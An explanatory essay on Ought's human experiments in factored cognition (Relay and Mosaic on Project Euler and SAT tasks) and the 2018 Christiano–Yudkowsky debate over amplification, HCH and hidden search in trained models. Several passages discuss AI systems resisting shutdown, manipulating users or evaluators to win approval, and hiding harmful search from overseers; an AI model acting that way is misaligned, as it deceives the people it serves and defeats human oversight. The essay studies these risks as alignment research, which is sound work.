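# Human experiments on factored cognition and their limited influence on theories of AI planning

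## Factored cognition and the picture of planning as hidden search

Factored cognition means splitting a thinking task into small, mostly independent pieces and giving each piece to someone who knows little of the whole. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their designers intend, became interested in it around 2018 because it seemed to offer a way to build very capable systems out of steps that people can read. Much other writing in the field is based on the expectation that a sufficiently advanced AI will choose its actions by comparing possible plans, and that this comparison will happen inside a trained system, where nobody can follow it. Both ideas are about how a machine might think through a hard problem, so one might expect evidence about either to change opinions about the other.

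Most of the evidence on factored cognition in people comes from Ought, a small non-profit. Andreas Stuhlmüller, a former Stanford researcher, founded it to "leverage machine learning to help people think", as quoted in Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2018)*. Ought and a few researchers close to it ran their experiments from September 2018 to the turn of 2020. Some years later, Ought moved most of its staff to a company named Elicit, and Ought (2023) announced that the non-profit expected to do little more itself.

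### One question in three pieces

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) uses the example of a city choosing between two designs for a public transit system. It splits the decision into three subquestions: how the designs compare in usefulness, how they compare in total cost, and what risks each one has.

The subquestions now go to three different people. The one who compares costs sees two sets of plans and a question about money. She doesn't know that a city is about to choose between them, and she never hears about the risks. If her question is still too big, she splits it into construction, maintenance, disruption to the city, and how to weigh a cost today against a cost in twenty years. Someone further down gets a question about interest rates on public debt without knowing that it concerns trains. Each person passes an answer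 back up, and the person at the top decides which design is better after reading three short replies and doing none of the research. That decision requires value judgments as well as addition, such as how much money a shorter wait is worth, and the hope is that these judgments enter the process where people combine the answers.

(In the paper the ones answering are copies of an AI system. Ought used people, and the structure is the same.)

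Experiments on factored cognition use workspaces and context limits. A workspace is a screen that shows a participant only one question and the material needed for it. A context limit caps what one participant may see or do, for example at ten minutes of work or 400 characters of text. In a workspace, the participant can reply, write notes, or ask subquestions, each of which opens a new workspace for someone else. Because nobody stays long and only written text passes between workspaces, any understanding that participants don't write down is lost and can't build up as the work continues.

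Factored cognition differs from the ordinary division of labour in that people working on the subtasks need not know what the overall task is. People who build a car in separate teams all know they are building a car. *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020), a write-up of one of the experiments, gives the example of a hard physics problem whose subtasks should be solvable by someone who has not seen the problem and need not know that it is about physics.

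Ought set out to test the hypothesis that, loosely stated, any cognitive task can be recursively decomposed into self-contained subtasks that take a person about ten minutes. *Recursively* means that splitting tasks is part of the work. A participant who finds a question too large must work out how to divide it within the same ten minutes, without being given a finished plan.

Part of this is trivially true. A tree of people who follow written rules can carry out any computer program, since each step of a program is simple. The tree could therefore run the right procedure for a problem, so if it fails, the reason must be that people who each have ten minutes could not find that procedure. The hardest cases seem to be those in which a person normally learns over a long time. A student who solves an exercise from the middle of a mathematics textbook has spent weeks on the earlier chapters,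 and it is not obvious what a chain of strangers could write down to replace those weeks. The hypothesis has a modest version, in which the tree matches one capable person who works on the problem for as long as it takes, and an ambitious version, more important for AI, in which larger and larger trees go well beyond that person.

### Why alignment researchers cared

Training a machine learning system requires a way to score what it does. In Go, the rules determine the score, and people can score the labelling of photographs. But no single person can take in enough of a task like setting economic policy or guarding a large computer network to judge whether the system did well, and waiting for the results takes years. Developers then tend to use something measurable that usually goes along with what they want. A system trained hard on this substitute may score well without doing what they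 want. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a system trained to raise users' reported satisfaction, which might learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

Cotra (2018), in *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, describes the same difficulty as a trade-off. Training a system to imitate a human expert keeps it within the range of known human behaviour, which makes it safer but limits it to roughly human ability. If developers instead reward it for results in the world, it can discover strategies that no human would have thought of, including some the developers will not like. The question is how to build a system that is aligned and also much more capable than the best humans.

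Factored cognition's suggested answer is to combine human judgments on small pieces, where they are reliable, into a judgment on the whole. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), a plain-language account of the same research, states two assumptions behind this approach. The first is that a person who cannot do the whole task can still identify its parts. If the task is defending a network, the parts might be attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and the way the two could interact. The second is that a person can do the smallest instances of the task directly, such as deciding whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

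The factored cognition hypothesis is about capability, which is easy to overlook because the people interested in it cared about safety. A commenter on Goldhaber and Evans' post explained that capability matters for safety because, if splitting up the work reduces a system's ability too much, developers will have strong incentives to build their systems some other way, and those systems may not be aligned.

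### HCH, amplification and distillation

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI and a member of Ought's board, made the proposal that gave the hypothesis its importance. The proposal includes both an ideal and a training method.

Ought's project page, *Factored Cognition*, leads up to the ideal with a thought experiment. It starts with the questions you could answer in 15 minutes with a computer. It then adds the ability to hand out up to 100 tasks during those 15 minutes to copies of yourself. Each copy also has 15 minutes by its own clock, but runs so fast that you see its answer at once. This would give you some 25 hours of thinking. If each copy has 100 copies of its own, the total rises to about 2,500 hours, more than a working year, and one further level brings it to more than a century of full-time work.

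HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", has a circular definition in which a person answers a question by consulting copies of the same person, who may consult further copies, and so on without end. Nobody can build it, but it is useful as a precise description of a target, the judgment a particular person would reach with unlimited help from exact copies of themselves.

Amplification takes one step towards the target by letting a question-answerer delegate to many copies of itself, which together are more capable than it is alone. Each added level of delegation multiplies the number of copies needed, so distillation trains one model to reproduce quickly what the slower, amplified group produces. The next round of amplification uses copies of this new model, each of which does in one call what the whole group did before.

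In the version that Christiano and colleagues built, a human expert H works with an AI system X, and four processes run side by side:

1. Draw a question. H asks a subquestion, X answers it, H asks another, and after a fixed number of these H writes an answer to the original. Store everything H did.
2. Train a second model, H′, to predict H's moves from the stored records, both the subquestions and the final answers.
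3. Let H′ stand in for H and run the same procedure on many more questions. This yields a large collection of questions with their answers.
4. Train X to give those answers directly, with no subquestions in between.

At first X answers at random, so the pair can answer only what H could answer alone. X learns those easy answers. H can then rely on X for the easy parts of somewhat harder questions, X learns the answers to these too, and the process continues, with the pair always slightly ahead of X by itself. Cotra compares it to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, in which a slow search through possible moves improves on a network's first guesses and the network then learns to guess what the search will find. Unlike Go, which has winners and losers, Christiano's scheme has no outside score, and the only standard for a good answer is how H combines the subanswers.

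If each agent in a tree like HCH asks just two subquestions, the tree has one agent at the top, two below, then four, and 100 levels hold 2^100 − 1 agents, or about 10^30. No one could run such a tree. But each round of amplification and distillation adds a level, so starting from a model that imitates one person, 99 rounds would approximate it if distillation copied perfectly every time. It won't, and how fast the errors accumulate is an open question. Still, a tree of this size need not resemble a committee of clever people, because it could try out possibilities on a scale no human organisation would consider.

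Short tasks suit this scheme because people have to supply the training data, and developers can record a great many samples of what a person does in ten minutes but very few of what a person does in ten years. Isolation also helps, because a participant who has seen only one question and one page of material has nothing in mind relevant to the task that the record leaves out. A model can therefore learn to predict what the person did from what the person saw. With a scientist three weeks into a project, most of what explains her next move is in her head. Learning to split a question may also take fewer examples than learning to solve it. On five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network of 64 points, Christiano and colleagues needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to break a question down, while ordinary training on correct answers took tens of millions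 of examples. The model being trained, X, learned almost as fast this way as it did from correct answers.

Those demonstrations came from a hand-written program, though, because the toy problems have known decompositions. The paper states that such experiments shed no light on whether humans can decompose interesting real-world tasks. Ought had little evidence on that question either by the summer of 2018. Ought (2018) reported only informal trials with single users, and one person who writes out an entire tree of questions remembers the context from one question to the next. Experiments with several participants were still needed, and planned, to find out how much harder the work becomes when participants are truly isolated from one another's context.

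### Consequentialist cognition and hidden search

The rival picture starts from *Consequentialist cognition*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment. The entry defines the term as choosing actions by predicting their results and picking those that lead to a preferred outcome. This is unrelated to consequentialism in ethics. A chess program that looks far ahead does this within the game by forecasting where each move leads, ranking the resulting positions, and playing the move with the best forecast. Humans do it across domains. For example, someone can choose a chess move to win a tournament, so that they can use the prize money to rent a car and buy milk.

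Eliezer Yudkowsky, who set out objections to amplification in 2018, is the best-known of the writers who expect advanced AI to work this way. The expectation matters because it leads to worrying behaviour with few further assumptions. If a system forecasts that being switched off would prevent the outcome it prefers, it has a reason to resist, almost whatever that outcome is. The planning is also hard to leave out, since much of an advanced AI's usefulness would come from finding ways to reach a result. According to Arbital, research into removing it could be productive, but the task would probably be deep and difficult.

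Hidden search is a narrower idea. It means that a trained system compares possible plans internally, in a form people cannot read. Programmers do not write the procedure that a neural network follows. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers until the network performs well, and if training happens to produce a procedure for searching through plans, that procedure is encoded in those numbers. Search in this sense is defined by internal structure, as it is in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), and good behaviour alone does not establish whether a system is searching.

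Arguments about planning as hidden search tend to conflate three questions: whether a system plans, where the planning takes place, and whether people can read it.

A system's behaviour doesn't always show whether it plans. Arbital describes a program that has learned to play the video game Pong and may have no model of what happens when it moves the paddle. It may just repeat what won before. As long as the game stays the same, one can predict its moves by assuming that it wants to win, even if it forecasts nothing. The tree of people working on the transit system does plan, because it predicts the costs and likely use of two designs and selects the one with the better results, even though the person who looked up interest rates wasn't planning anything. Factored cognition is therefore a way of carrying out consequentialist cognition, and proof that it worked would not be evidence that advanced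 AI will do without plans.

In the transit example, the planning happens mostly in the messages between participants, and the rest happens in each participant's head. The context limit keeps the second part small, because ten minutes and one page of material leave participants little room to form a plan of their own. By contrast, an imitator that reproduces in one pass what a human planner would do must represent the planning somewhere inside itself, as the Arbital entry points out.

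Planning inside a system can still be readable. A chess program plans internally, but its programmers can print out every line of play it considered because they wrote the search. Nobody could read 10^30 messages, though, even if all the planning were in the open, and participants might come to write in a shorthand that outsiders cannot follow. One commenter under Goldhaber and Evans' post described the aim as a system in which each unit devotes all its computation to the question in front of it and every message passes in plain English where an operator can see it. That describes the tree before distillation. Christiano and colleagues state that the decomposition is gone after distillation, and that the trained model may solve the task in a totally different way from the human. They count this as an advantage, since solving a problem as a whole is often much more efficient than solving its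 pieces separately. For anyone worried about hidden search, it means that people may be unable to follow how the trained model works even if they could read every step of the process that produced it.

Cotra gives three conditions for the whole scheme to succeed. Distillation must copy an aligned overseer without introducing misaligned optimization, and amplification must combine aligned agents without introducing it either. At least some people must also be able, given enough assistants, memory and time, to solve any problem that an arbitrarily intelligent system could solve. Ought was using human experiments to gather evidence on amplification and on how far people can get with it. The worry about hidden search mainly concerns distillation, which experiments with only human participants do not include.

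## The 2018 exchange that proposed an experiment as the test

In May 2018, a few months before Ought's experiments began, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky is a researcher, published his *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*. Yudkowsky had written his objections in March, with almost no editing, and Christiano had added comments. The published version places those comments within the argument, so Christiano's reply to one objection often appears before Yudkowsky's next objection.

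Yudkowsky warns that he may be criticising his own misunderstanding of the proposal. His general complaint is that Christiano can answer each objection separately, but each answer seems to make some other difficulty worse. He could not find a single, fully specified setup in which amplification would produce a system that was both powerful and safe.

### A bureaucracy in which nobody sees the whole

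Yudkowsky had once pressed Christiano to say what a large group of small agents would look like before training compressed it into one model. Christiano described people who each live for a single day and pass around the phone numbers of other agents, without any of them knowing the overall picture. Yudkowsky called this a Chinese Room Bureaucracy, after a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. In it, a man who knows only English follows written rules for handling pieces of paper, and the papers that leave his room are good answers in Chinese. Searle argued that nothing in the room understands Chinese. Yudkowsky instead grants that the whole system understands Chinese although the man does not, and points out that the man then has no way to express his own taste in a restaurant order.

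Yudkowsky's argument has four steps:

1. A person's good intentions guide a result only where the person understands how the result comes about.
2. In the bureaucracy, no member understands which actions of the whole have which consequences, or why.
3. The whole can still act on an understanding that none of its members has, as the room does with Chinese.
4. So the members' good intentions, taken alone, give no reason to expect the whole to act well.

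This conclusion leaves open that the whole might act well for some other reason, and Yudkowsky asks Christiano to name it. To show that a reason is needed, Yudkowsky imagines training good and moral people to operate the parts of a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time. Their goodness does not make the machine's program good. Letting them write a different symbol when their conscience demands it doesn't help, because none of them can tell which symbol would matter.

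Step 2 looks like the weakest step when applied to a tree of questions. In the transit example, the person at the top knows that a city is choosing between two designs. A commenter on LessWrong, a forum that also carries the exchange, compared such a tree to a company whose executives lack the details but have a good idea of the whole, and which usually behaves only moderately badly. This comparison is more reassuring for some subjects than for others. An official can follow a report that one design costs a third less. But if the reports rest on mathematics she cannot follow, she is in much the same position as the man in the room, and Yudkowsky thinks advanced work would often be like that.

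Christiano agreed that aligned parts do not guarantee an aligned whole, but replied that he had never relied on such a guarantee. He thought systems become unaligned because of specific optimization pressures, where optimization means searching for whatever does best by some measure. He wanted to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimization internally, combine them in a way that adds capability without adding harmful optimization, and repeat. When a commenter accused him of claiming to have removed the pressure, he answered that he had stated a goal. He also said the pressure could return, because people might optimize deliberately to keep up with competitors, patterns of text that tend to get passed on might spread through the group, and a person might sometimes begin to pursue harmful ends.

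Christiano made a larger concession when Yudkowsky described a group big enough to run a genetic algorithm, which generates many candidate answers, keeps those that score best, varies them and repeats. If the score is how strongly the members approve of an answer, then after enough rounds the winners will be answers that manipulate the members into approving, even though every member did an honest job. Christiano said he definitely agreed that aligned agents can carry out unaligned optimization, and wrote that this would put the project back where it started.

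The same danger can arise without anybody choosing a genetic algorithm. In March 2018, Christiano's *Prize for probable problems* offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. One entrant, Eric Langlois, noted that it is tempting to use the tree to ask what an action would lead to and how good that outcome is, then repeat both questions for other actions. Each question looks harmless, but together they amount to consequentialist cognition. Langlois expected this to fail wherever a person might misjudge an outcome. The more actions the tree compares, the more likely it is that the top-rated one ranks first because its outcome was misjudged.

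### Inventing Hessian-free optimization in one-day lives

Christiano had challenged Yudkowsky to name something that a system of this kind could not do. In reply, Yudkowsky described copies of an agent that each run for at most one day in total. The agent knows arithmetic and little other mathematics, but is bright enough to understand algebra by the end of the day. Yudkowsky asked how a system of such agents could ever invent Hessian-free optimization without merely operating a computer that runs some other AI.

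Hessian-free optimization trains a neural network using both the slope of its error and how that slope changes from place to place, without writing down the full table of those changes, called the Hessian. For a network with a million adjustable numbers, the table would have a trillion entries. *Saddle-free Hessian-free Optimization* (2015) describes a shortcut that takes time proportional to the million instead. Martens, in *Deep learning via Hessian-free optimization* (2010), used the method to train deep networks without the preliminary training stage that others had relied on, and got better results on the same tasks. Yudkowsky admitted that the example was slightly out of date, but he chose it because no everyday comparison explains it. One can explain a second derivative in terms of acceleration, but he doubted that any metaphor would let someone without calculus use this method in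 a design. Even if a good metaphor existed, a person without calculus would be very unlikely to think of it.

The first agent spends her day learning algebra, perhaps notices something that points towards calculus, and leaves a note about it. The second starts again from arithmetic and needs her whole day to learn enough to understand the note, so she has no time to build on it. If one agent has to hold all the understanding, the chain never gets past algebra, however many days it runs. A LessWrong commenter had the same worry about a relay of scientists, each of whom might spend a week digesting the earlier work and run out of time before adding anything.

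One way round this is to give the agents rules in place of understanding. The shortcut at the centre of the method can be approximated by measuring the slopes of the error at one setting of the network, measuring them again a small step away, and dividing the difference by the size of the step:

Hv ≈ (∇f(w + εv) − ∇f(w)) / ε

Here f is the error, w the current setting, v the direction of the step, ε its size, ∇f the list of slopes, and H the table that nobody writes out. An agent who receives the two lists of slopes needs only arithmetic to get the right answer, and she can do it without knowing what the answer is for. But she can't work out why anyone would want this quantity, and it is hard to see how adding more agents like her would supply the idea. Yudkowsky compares agents in this role to an immortal dog trained to operate a Turing machine.

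Christiano hopes for something in between, where the group divides the knowledge as well as the labour. One person could be responsible for condition A on a theory and another for condition B, while a third works with "the theory that satisfies both" and holds neither condition in mind. He argued in the comments that people can distribute anything they can formalise, and that intuition is a fast way to reach conclusions that the formal steps would reach slowly. He acknowledged that if the members only manipulate a theory formally, they will find it harder to tell whether it is just making predictions or is itself an optimizer. He also granted, crediting the researcher Wei Dai, that some skills come only from long practice in one brain. A group that sees the task in small pieces cannot draw on such a skill and has to rebuild it from scratch.

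Yudkowsky also questioned how far the improvement could go. He imagined a network that plays Go somewhat better the longer it runs, but only up to a point. Training a second network to jump straight to the first one's later states, and then running it further, would not get past that point, because there is no outside signal of whether the moves are improving. Christiano agreed that amplification can do no better than letting the human think for as long as they like. He didn't consider this a serious objection because he believed that humans, even those with only a short time each, eventually converge on good enough answers.

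Yudkowsky doubted it. He understood that the first agents in a realistic version would be less able than an average person, and he wasn't sure that people with an IQ of 90 who live for one day would ever invent the wheel. He wrote that he did not know how to continue the argument if Christiano simply had an intuition that they would work out Hessian-free optimization.

Christiano thought an obvious way to continue was to "actually run the experiment", but he first wanted to know what Yudkowsky expected to work and not to work. He was not going to attempt Hessian-free optimization itself, because developing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of the time. He thought he could do things he considered even harder, but he didn't know what Yudkowsky would consider harder. A little later he described the matter as a disagreement about whether people can decompose cognitive work, and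 hoped they could find simple, concrete tasks on which their intuitions differed and test them. Rohin Shah, who summarised the exchange in his *Alignment Newsletter*, also considered this part of the disagreement empirical. He had a weak intuition that many important tasks are hard to decompose, and was optimistic that experiments would settle the question.

### Three claims in dispute

A dispute about decomposition is only part of what the two men disagreed about. Their exchange contains three claims, which broadly match Cotra's three conditions, and any of them could fail while the others hold:

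- **Capability:** short steps by people who see little of the whole can add up to high capability.
- **Composition:** the good intentions of the members survive when the members are combined.
- **Imitation:** a model trained to imitate the group contains no harmful search of its own.

Experiments with people bear directly on capability. In the comments on the LessWrong copy, a sceptic estimated roughly where the limit might lie. Christiano asked whether 100,000 scientists, thinking for a week each in succession, could really fail to match one scientist thinking for a year. The commenter would have been surprised if they failed, since a week seemed long enough to absorb what earlier scientists had learned and add to it. Ten minutes seemed too short, and the commenter doubted that ten million scientists with ten minutes each, nearly two centuries of thought in total, could match one scientist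 with a week, unless they became "human transistors" who carry out steps of a computation they don't understand.

Ought chose a limit of only ten minutes, so a clear success would have been strong evidence. A failure is harder to interpret, because the participants may have needed more practice, better tools or more colleagues. Such an experiment is also easier than Yudkowsky's test case, because volunteers who already know calculus bring years of schooling to their ten minutes, whereas his agents have to reach calculus from arithmetic. That advantage may be fair when testing a scheme that would imitate educated humans.

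Another commenter, replying to *Prize for probable problems*, wanted Ought to include problems that require creative insight, where a solution suddenly occurs to someone after hours or years of thought and they cannot say how they found it. For such cases, Christiano proposed that a group could replace the insight with a brute-force search through possible solutions, provided that it could evaluate them securely. He recognised that this search would introduce powerful optimization, which might find a "solution" that works by attacking the evaluators. Some of the most natural ways to gain capability therefore put composition at risk.

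Human experiments provide only weak evidence about composition. Twenty volunteers working on a textbook problem are not running a powerful search, and nobody gains from a manipulated answer, so probably nothing bad would happen even if Yudkowsky is right. Langlois won $3,000 of Christiano's prize for a related point, that showing each member only a little information may protect that member from manipulation, but the group can probably still run any program that someone encodes in its input. He compared this to attacks that take over software by stringing together fragments of its own code. William Saunders added that members who see very little would also have trouble noticing such an attack. If harmful inputs are rare, researchers would not learn much from a few hundred clean runs. They could still learn something from whether the person at the top can explain why an answer is right, or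 whether participants gradually start following rules that none of them understands.

Experiments with people have almost no bearing on the question of imitation, because they leave out distillation. Yudkowsky's worry starts with the difficulty of checking what a trained system does besides its task. Developers who reward a program for solving a Rubik's Cube can easily verify that it solves the cube, but not that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send out mobile phone signals. He found Christiano's idea interesting because an exact imitation of a human would have only the properties the human has. But he thinks exact imitation is harder than superior ability. A person is much smarter than a pocket calculator and still needs pencil and paper to imitate one. A system able to imitate people well would therefore be powerful itself, and if its imitation is only good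 enough to fool a human judge, it may contain anything that a human judge can't detect.

Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible. He planned to rely on a smarter overseer with some view into the model's workings, and on training methods aimed at the model's worst behaviour rather than its average behaviour. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* records that he was optimistic about such methods and MIRI was pessimistic. The things it lists that could change his mind include whether AIs become deceptive and how they respond to simple oversight, which can only be found out with trained AIs.

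There is one indirect connection. The smarter overseer that Christiano meant to use against hidden search is supposed to come from amplification, and he loses it if short steps can't add up to high capability. Bad results could therefore have made him more pessimistic about the whole scheme. Good results would have given Yudkowsky a reason to drop only one of his objections, since a group of people could solve every problem put to it without making the trained model any safer.

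### What each side named in advance

Yudkowsky could have named a task that was small enough to run and that he expected isolated people to fail. He deserves some credit for naming Hessian-free optimization, since he had to pick something for which no crisp algorithm was known. But nobody could run it, and the exchange contains no smaller task that would have changed his mind if people had succeeded at it. He also excluded groups that merely operate a machine. That is reasonable, but without a way to tell such a group from one that really shares an understanding, he could have dismissed almost any success as people running an algorithm they don't understand.

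He listed what he would have to believe before he took a practical interest in amplification. Imperfect imitations would have to preserve the goodness of the people they imitate. Together, they would also need enough cognitive power for a decisive act in the world, and the alignment of the parts would have to carry over to the whole. He required all of this at once, along with conditions on cost and trust, so a successful experiment on decomposition would have met only part of one requirement. Anyone who read the list in 2018 could have predicted that results from human volunteers would not change his mind much.

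Christiano came closer than Yudkowsky did to naming a set of problems, a number of participants and a date after which failure would count against him. In a comment under the LessWrong copy, evidently his, he wrote that there was a good chance people could learn, with moderate training and experience, to break up tasks like the design of Hessian-free optimization into tiny pieces, in a way that looked fair and without acting as transistors. If they could, he was optimistic about getting good demonstrations within something like one to two years. He did not expect complete demonstrations on hard tasks. Either machine learning would have to automate part of the work, or ordinary people would do some parts by thinking in the usual way and expand them into small steps only when challenged.

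This forecast has a task and a date, but it doesn't define a good demonstration or a fair decomposition. Two years later a reader asked whether the demonstrations had appeared, and Christiano answered, "I think not." He was happy with the progress on somewhat easier questions, though it had been much slower than he had hoped. He said that enough progress on a set of even easier physics problems would satisfy the spirit of the forecast. He invited the reader to check again in another year and to treat a lack of improvement as further evidence. He said his own views had changed mostly about people, institutions and getting things done, and that others should naturally update differently.

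## Solving problems in short steps, by chain and by question tree

In autumn 2018, a few months after Christiano suggested the experiment, Ought had volunteers try two designs that test *factored generation*, or splitting up the work of producing an answer. In Relay, people work on a problem one after another in ten-minute turns, and each can read everything the earlier players left. In Mosaic, each person gets one question from a branching tree of questions and sees little else. Most of the problems in both designs went unsolved, and it is hard to work out why.

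### Relay

Buck Shlegeris, a co-author of the 2018 paper on amplification, proposed the game in 2017 after reading Christiano's blog. In his version, an organiser emails a hard programming problem to the first player, who has ten minutes to write the email that the second player will receive. New players continue in this way until one has the answer. His sample problem, which he didn't know how to solve, was to find the smallest cube whose digits can be rearranged into exactly five cubes. He didn't think he would get far in ten minutes, but he was 75% confident that he could solve it in five hours.

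He imagined that the first player might list three possible approaches at the top of the email instead of working on the problem directly. The next three players would have the tasks of investigating and summarising these approaches. A later player's task would be to read the three summaries, pursue the best approach, and return to the list if it failed. Nobody would have to remember the plan, because it would be in the email.

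Shlegeris considered it an open question how much slower this would be than ordinary work, and how the slowdown would depend on the length of a turn. Ten-second turns seemed impossible to him, and two-week turns seemed much easier than ten-minute ones. The slowdown would also depend on the kind of task. Building the visible part of a web application often follows an obvious order, so he guessed that it would take less than twice as long in a relay. But he thought that copies of him working in ten-minute turns without translation tools probably could not translate a complicated English sentence into idiomatic French, however many took part. He admitted that this example was unfair, since the translation would take him a long time anyway. Such translation resembles the skills that Christiano later conceded to Wei Dai, which come only from long practice in one brain.

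Ben Goldhaber built a web app for the game and ran it from September to November 2018. Players had a shared document for notes and a code editor in the browser. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing short programs. One of the simpler ones is to find how many ways 100 can be written as a sum of at least two positive integers. A solution usually needs a mathematical idea as well as working code, and the site checks the answer automatically, so it is clear whether a chain has succeeded. Goldhaber and Evans thought the problems would take one player working alone 20 to 90 minutes, and they expected the relay to be substantially slower.

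Relay is factored cognition only in a loose sense, since every player received the whole problem and all the notes. The app didn't require players to divide the problem up, because Ought wanted to see which strategies they would come up with on their own. The ten-minute limit was supposed to encourage them to divide it. A player who can't both understand a problem and advance it in ten minutes can only help by doing a smaller task that somebody has already prepared.

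### Four solved problems

In December 2018 Ought reported that 98 people had signed up and had made 281 attempts on 40 problems, for a total of about 47 hours. They solved four of the problems. (Goldhaber and Evans, writing in 2020, give 103 volunteers and 48 hours.)

Players solved only four of the forty problems, but many of the others received little work. Fifteen problems received fewer than five attempts. Players solved two of those quickly, and the other thirteen had at most 40 minutes of work each. One problem received 41 attempts. Excluding that problem and the four successes, the remaining 35 averaged about six attempts each, or roughly an hour of work, which is about as long as a single competent person might have needed for many of them.

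For the four solved problems, Goldhaber and Evans give the relay time and an estimate of how long one person would have taken. The last two columns are calculated from those figures.

| Relay time | Ten-minute turns | Estimated time for one person | Ratio | Minutes lost per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 min | 3 | 27 min | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 40 min | 4 | 24 min | 1.7 | 4.0 |
| 70 min | 7 | 30 min | 2.3 | 5.7 |
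| 100 min | 10 | 60 min | 1.7 | 4.0 |
| 240 min in all | 24 | 141 min | 1.7 | 4.1 |

To get the last column, suppose that a player loses *r* minutes of each turn to reading the notes and writing new ones, and makes progress at a normal speed for the rest. A turn of length *L* then contains *L* − *r* useful minutes, and

ratio = L / (L − r)

With ten-minute turns, an overall ratio of 1.7 means that players lost about four minutes per turn. This is a rough model, and nobody timed the reading, but it suggests an answer to Shlegeris's question about turn length. If the loss stays at four minutes, 20-minute turns lower the ratio to 1.25 and five-minute turns raise it to 5. With four-minute turns, players lose the whole turn, so the chain never finishes, however many players join.

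A slowdown by a factor of 1.7 would not be a great obstacle to amplification, where running an extra copy of the model takes fairly little compute. A ratio that grew with problem difficulty would be much worse. The table shows no such growth, since the longest problem has the same ratio as the shortest, but four problems are far too few to reveal a trend.

The four are also a biased sample, because a ratio can be calculated only for problems that the relay solved. For an unsolved problem, the time that players spent is only a minimum. The chain of 41 players, for example, used up to 410 minutes on a problem that would presumably have taken one person no more than 90, so its ratio is at least 4.6. If the players would never have solved it, no finite ratio would be right. The figure of 1.7 therefore describes how slow a relay is when it succeeds, and an average over all forty problems would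 be higher by an unknown amount. Goldhaber and Evans warn against comparing the two sets of times directly for this reason. They conclude that a relay of inexperienced players is "probably less efficient" than ordinary work on these problems, and they say "probably" because they never ran a rigorous comparison.

### The chain of 41 players

In the longest chain, participants worked on a Project Euler problem that involves counting the step numbers below 10^40 that contain every digit from 0 to 9. In a step number, such as 45656, neighbouring digits differ by one. There are too many candidates to list, so a sensible program builds them up digit by digit. For each group of partial numbers, it needs to keep only the length, the last digit, and a record of which digits have appeared. The record can be a row of ten yes-or-no entries, which programmers call a bitmask.

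The players made substantial progress with a program of this sort, but one line wrongly marked the first digit of each new number as not having appeared. The error was still there when the last of the 41 players stopped, and Goldhaber and Evans think it probably contributed to the failure.

An error like this is easy to catch with the right test. Only one ten-digit number meets both conditions, 9876543210, which anyone can work out by hand in a minute or two. Its first digit never appears again, so a program with the faulty line would miss the 9 and report a count of zero. Someone who doesn't think of this test has to find the error by reading the code, which requires understanding both the counting method and how the code implements it. Ten minutes is not much time for that when dozens of strangers wrote the code. A person working alone would make the same kind of mistake, but she would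 still remember what each line was for.

Other chains came closer to succeeding. In one puzzle, players had to calculate part of the area under a crinkled shape called the blancmange curve, to eight decimal places. After 13 attempts their answer was off by 0.00000001. This counts as a failure, although the error has little to do with whether people can divide up a problem. On another puzzle, Empty Chairs, seven players in succession improved a heavily mathematical solution but did not finish it.

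Prize Strings is the success that Goldhaber and Evans present in most detail. The puzzle is to count the attendance records possible over 30 days if a child is never absent three days running and is late at most once. Players quickly built on each other's work and had the answer after three attempts. To extend a record by a day, a program only has to track whether the child has already been late and how many days in a row she has just missed, which makes six cases. A player who sees this can explain it in two sentences, and the next player can turn them into code without working it out again. The step-number puzzle has a similar structure but many more cases, so players have more to hand over and more chances to make a mistake.

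### What a volunteer found useful

One of the volunteers later said that a turn felt a lot like coming back to a project of one's own after a break, and that poor notes made it harder. Some problems were simple enough to understand and follow within the turn. Others came with a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried, with no clear next step. In a few cases the volunteer needed the whole ten minutes to read the problem and the notes (*r* = 10 in the formula above) and had no time left even to rephrase anything.

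The same volunteer made the most progress when someone had left a definite next step. On one problem about prime numbers, the next step in the notes was to find a fast way to test whether a number is prime. That task fits into ten minutes and doesn't require understanding the larger problem. The players had arrived at factored cognition in the full sense without being told to. But the volunteer added that work couldn't always be divided this way, and gave finding a bug as an example of work that often requires understanding everything at once.

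Players invented other ways to cut down the reading. Early on, they started to label their notes with square brackets and to strike through what was out of date, so that the next person would know what to skip. On a puzzle about prime triples, several players spent their turns cleaning up the document and writing down next steps. Ought listed three strategies that seemed to help:

- Spend part of the turn preparing the next one, for example by restating the problem in simpler terms.
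- Write tests for the parts of the solution.
- Keep a list of tasks that separates those ready to be done from those that are still too vague.

A reader of the 2020 write-up wondered whether unsolvable problems might become solvable if, every few turns, a player did nothing but organise the notes. The volunteer replied that players had thought of this and had written it into at least one of the documents. The idea is promising because such a player lowers *r* for everyone who follows. Whether it would be enough depends on how far players can compress the notes without losing something a later player needs, and Goldhaber's runs were too short and too varied to test that.

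Goldhaber concluded that the software should let a player hide whatever the next player doesn't need, since it was hard to know where to look in a large document. Goldhaber also concluded that it helps to decide first what a piece of work should return to the person who asked for it, because this makes the task clearer to the person doing it and the result easier to combine with others.

### Mosaic

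Mosaic, the second design, uses isolated workspaces to enforce the separation that Relay leaves to the players.

In July 2018 the app could not yet distribute work among several users, so Ought planned to have a human manager assign work by hand in trials with about five people. The manager's job proved harder than expected, so a contractor, Zak Miller, wrote a scheduler. It prevented two people from working on the same workspace at once, spread the effort evenly over the main questions, and held a question back until its subquestions had answers.

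With the scheduler in place, Ought held seven one-hour online sessions, about one a week. Each had seven to ten participants from OpenAI, MIRI and similar organisations, so some of Yudkowsky's colleagues could try the method. In all but one session, the groups worked on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college admission test. Participants generally had 90 seconds in a workspace. In the second session, the group worked on five questions, each with its own tree, and discussed strategy and problems in a chat. The sessions took about 50 person-hours in total, including the discussions.

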